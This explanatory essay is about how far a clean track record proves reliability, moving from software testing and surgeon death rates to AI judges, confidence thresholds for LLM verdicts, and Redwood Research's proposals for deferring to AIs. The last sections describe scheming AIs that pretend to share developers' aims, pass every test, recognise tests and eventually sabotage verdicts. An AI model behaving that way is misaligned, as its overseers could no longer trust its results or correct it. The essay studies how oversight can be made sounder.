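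Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability less and less. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures after the fix can show that it hasn't. A developer who rewrites an AI judge's instructions after every mistake has the same problem.

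Computing has become much cheaper since then, so developers can now simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but consider their basic argument still valid. With more test cases, the main doubt becomes whether the test setup and its answers are right. If one label in 500 is wrong, that error rate is twice the limit of one error in 1,000. They also reject a single numerical limit for all systems. What a test can establish depends on how much testing someone can do and how confident they need to be.

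### Surgeons with too few operations

In June 2013, England's National Health Service began publishing the death rates of individual surgeons' patients. The statistician Kate Walker and colleagues studied whether surgeons operate often enough for these figures to reveal poor performance. They defined poor performance as twice the national death rate and used a 5% significance test, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*.

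Heart surgeons typically did about 100 operations a year and bowel cancer surgeons about ten, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013). Bowel cancer surgeons would have needed to do ten times as many operations for one year's data to identify even six in ten poor performers. With three years of data, about three quarters of surgeons had done enough heart or hip fracture operations, compared with 17% for bowel cancer and 9% for removal of the stomach or esophagus. Five years of data raised those last two figures to about a third, but combining years ignores changes in a surgeon's skill and practice (Healio, 2013).

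Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, did a similar analysis with the published figures for 2010 to 2014:

| Operation | Average death rate | Typical surgeon's cases | Cases needed | Death rate to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 3.0% | 55 | Over 200 | 3 times average |
| Stomach or esophagus cancer | 4.5% | 23 | 300 | 2 times average |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% | 48 | Over 500 | 5 times average |
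| Thyroid removal | 0.08% | 69 | More than a career | 5 times average |
| Weight-loss surgery | 0.07% | 75 | More than a career | 5 times average |

The colon cancer figure gives a 90% chance of detecting a surgeon that bad, and the next two figures give an 80% chance. With the 55 colon operations a typical surgeon had done, the chance was only about 20%.

A clean record can be weak evidence of skill, as it is in thyroid surgery. A surgeon whose patients die at the average rate has a 95% chance of no deaths in 69 operations, and one with five times that rate still has a 76% chance. A record with no deaths is therefore only 1.25 times as likely for the average surgeon. Harrison and colleagues were not surprised that all but one surgeon across six kinds of operation were rated acceptable in the published figures. They warn that a death rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence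 of acceptable performance, and Walker's team wrote that such figures would probably lead to "false complacency."

The same mistake is easy to make with an AI overseer that has never missed a dangerous output. An overseer that misses one in ten dangerous outputs would still have a perfect record 59% of the time if it had seen only five.

### What can stand in for a longer record

Few developers can collect thousands of checked verdicts for every overseer, so they may look for other evidence, such as experience with similar overseers. If the last ten overseers trained the same way all turned out to be fit, and the developer knew nothing else, the chance that the next one is unfit would be 1 in 12, by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to methods of building software. This estimate assumes that the new overseer resembles the old ones in every way that matters, and nobody has a good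 measure of that resemblance. Developers could also use ability tests, but these predicted forecasters' accuracy only weakly.

A strong prior belief that an overseer is reliable can greatly shorten a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an overseer never makes mistakes, and that if it does make them, all error rates are equally likely. The expected error rate after n clean cases is then 1/(n + 2)², which falls below one in 1,000 after 30 cases. That prior might be reasonable for a simple program that compares two numbers. For a person or an AI model judging open-ended work, a 50% chance of perfection is hard to defend, and 30 clean cases do little to test it.

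*Near-misses* are errors that did little harm or that another safeguard caught. They are more common than harmful errors, so their rate is easier to measure. If there are 50 near-misses for every harmful error, the limit of one harmful error in 1,000 verdicts corresponds to one near-miss in 20, and 59 verdicts without a near-miss would meet the 95% standard. Harrison and colleagues similarly recommend judging surgeons on common outcomes that matter to patients. However, estimating the ratio requires having seen a fair number of harmful errors. The ratio may also differ between overseers, because one who is careful about small things could still consistently miss a dangerous flaw.

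Another option is to pool the records of similar overseers, much as both surgical studies suggest reporting rare outcomes by hospital. If 20 reviewers each have 150 clean verdicts, the team's 3,000 verdicts put its average error rate below one in 1,000. But a reviewer who makes one error in 100 would still have 150 clean verdicts in a row 22% of the time. The pooled record therefore justifies relying on the team if it divides the work as before, but not giving all the work to one member.

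Having two overseers judge every case also helps less than it seems to, because both may err on the same cases. If each makes one error in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one case in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that even separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and each overseer is wrong on 9.1% of hard cases and 0.1% of easy ones, with errors independent within each group. Each still makes one error in 100 overall, but both are wrong on about one case in 1,200.

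Finally, a developer can read the overseer's reasoning. This can reveal a right verdict reached for a bad reason, which would count as a success in a track record. But a person's or AI model's explanation may not describe how it reached the verdict, and the reader may miss the flaw. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even a mathematical proof about a program has a related limit, because it applies to a formal description of the program and not to the program in actual use. In 2011 they also complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties of software turned out to be false. Without similar records for overseers' explanations, it is hard to say how many error-free verdicts a convincing explanation can replace.

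Combining several kinds of evidence should help, but Littlewood and Strigini expect only a modest improvement. That improvement may be enough for an overseer allowed one error in 100.

### Trusting some verdicts and checking the rest

A developer can apply the cost rule separately to each of an overseer's verdicts. If a check costs $5 and an error costs $20, the developer should check verdicts that have more than a 25% chance of being wrong and accept the others. This requires a good estimate of that chance, but AI judges are often overconfident.

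Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use labeled cases to decide how confident an AI judge must be before anyone accepts its verdict. The judge compares two answers, and the label is the answer that most human annotators preferred. The method works like this:

1. Collect a labeled sample. The experiments used 500 cases.
2. Look only at the verdicts about which the judge is most confident, and calculate an upper bound on how often it disagrees with people.
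3. Lower the confidence threshold in steps, and stop before the bound exceeds the permitted rate of disagreement.
4. In use, accept verdicts above the threshold and send the other cases to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

Jung and colleagues measure the judge's confidence by showing it a few examples of one annotator's preferences, asking for a verdict, and repeating this for several annotators. Confidence is high when the verdicts agree. On one set of chatbot answers, this method more than halved GPT-4's average calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its rate of agreement with people.

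The developer chooses the level of agreement and the acceptable risk of missing it. If the target is 90% and the acceptable risk is 10%, the labeled sample has at least a 90% chance of producing thresholds that meet the target on new cases of the same kind. In 1,000 trials on summaries, the method met the target 90.8% of the time. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its stated confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of trials.

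Stricter targets left more cases without a verdict, as the results in *Trust or Escalate* show:

| Target agreement with people | Cases that received a verdict |
|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 28.9% |

These judges are now old, and better ones should decide more cases. But even these could have saved money in the example with $20 errors, if disagreeing with the human majority counts as an error. Checking every verdict costs $5 per case. Accepting all of GPT-4's verdicts, about 21% of which were wrong by this standard, costs an average of about $4.20 per case. Accepting 55.7% of verdicts, with 10% of those wrong, and checking the rest costs about $3.30.

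If each error cost $5,000, the same system would be useless, because a 10% error rate is 100 times the limit. A stricter threshold wouldn't help without more labels. Even if the judge were confident and right on all 500 labeled cases, the method could guarantee only an error rate below about one in 220. To guarantee a rate below one in 1,000 at the 90% confidence level, the judge would have to be right on 2,302 labeled cases without an error.

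*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts more verdicts by offering a weaker guarantee. It limits the average error rate over all the labeled samples a developer might have drawn, but any particular sample could produce a threshold that is too lenient. The method runs the judge on each pair of answers in both orders and averages the results, so that a preference for whichever answer comes first looks like uncertainty. In tests with a 10% limit, the average error rate was just under 10%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as baseline methods. For a limit of one in 1,000, it would need 1,000 clean cases. This is close to the 998 from the uniform prior because both numbers concern an average.

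Any method of this kind must leave some cases undecided. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that if a judge is wrong on a share μ of cases and the limit is α, it must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases, even if it declines only those it would have got wrong. For GPT-4 on the summaries, with a 10% limit, the minimum is about 12%. Jung and colleagues' system, which also used weaker judges, declined 44%, largely because the judges couldn't identify exactly which of their verdicts were wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reduces the number of undecided cases by giving uncertain ones a second kind of evaluation before the judge decides whether to decline.

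All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the labeled ones, so they can fail if the system under review learns which bad outputs the judge confidently accepts. They also apply to accepted verdicts as a whole, so the error rate on a particular subject could be much higher. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that such guarantees don't certify verdicts as correct, and recommends keeping human oversight where the stakes are high.

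### Deferring to AI systems

The stakes are highest when a developer wants AI systems to take over work that people can't check at all. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes full *deference* as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. People could then no longer stop the AIs if they turned out to be hostile.

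Trust can also grow in stages. A developer might defer to AIs in some areas that are hard to check while people keep doing the work in others, such as strategy. Greenblatt expects *task-by-task deference* to be important well before full deference. Under this approach, the developer would rely on an AI's results for certain tasks but still restrict what it can do while working on them, for example by limiting its access to other systems.

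Greenblatt proposes several kinds of test:

- research in another field that people can check, such as string theory, with known results kept out of the AI's training data;
- trial work in the fields where the developer wants to use the AI;
- interviews and exams on narrower skills, such as reproducing good human judgments on a few conceptual problems;
- "honeypots," which give the AI an easy chance to do something forbidden;
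- attempts to reproduce or improve on unpublished research, which the AI can't have seen;
- long trial projects that resemble the real job.

A trial project could take a fifth as long as the work planned after deference. If the AIs work 50 times as fast as people, even the trial could involve work that would take many people several years. The main difficulty is judging the result, which might take people months or years, so a developer could run only a few such trials. Under a uniform prior, five successes in five trials would give the next project a six in seven chance of success, which is far too low for an irreversible decision.

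Greenblatt therefore wants developers to study how results change with the quality of oversight. They could train AIs with deliberately weak oversight, then see how well the AIs behave on harder tasks that better-informed people can still check. If behavior hardly depends on the quality of oversight, that is some reason to expect the AIs to behave similarly on tasks that nobody can check. Greenblatt expects such tests to help developers improve their systems, but not to provide much assurance.

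Most of this discussion assumes that developers have dealt with *scheming* separately. A scheming AI pretends to share its developer's aims while working against them, so it would try to pass every test. The proposal also sets aside outsiders who tamper with the AI and AIs that behave differently because they recognize a test. These are large assumptions. If there is a 1% chance that an overseer is scheming and will eventually sabotage a verdict at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000, and clean tests may not reduce it, as with the hostile overseer in the five-round example. Greenblatt thinks that for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining risk would come from scheming.

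Greenblatt doesn't offer a required success rate, and is very uncertain how anyone would estimate the chance that deference goes well. Whether to defer also depends on the alternatives. More testing carries its own risk, because a less careful developer might build a more dangerous system in the meantime. A developer with plenty of time should keep making deference safer as long as this reduces risk more than giving the AIs extra time would. With very little time left, Greenblatt thinks it could even make sense to defer to AIs that are probably scheming.
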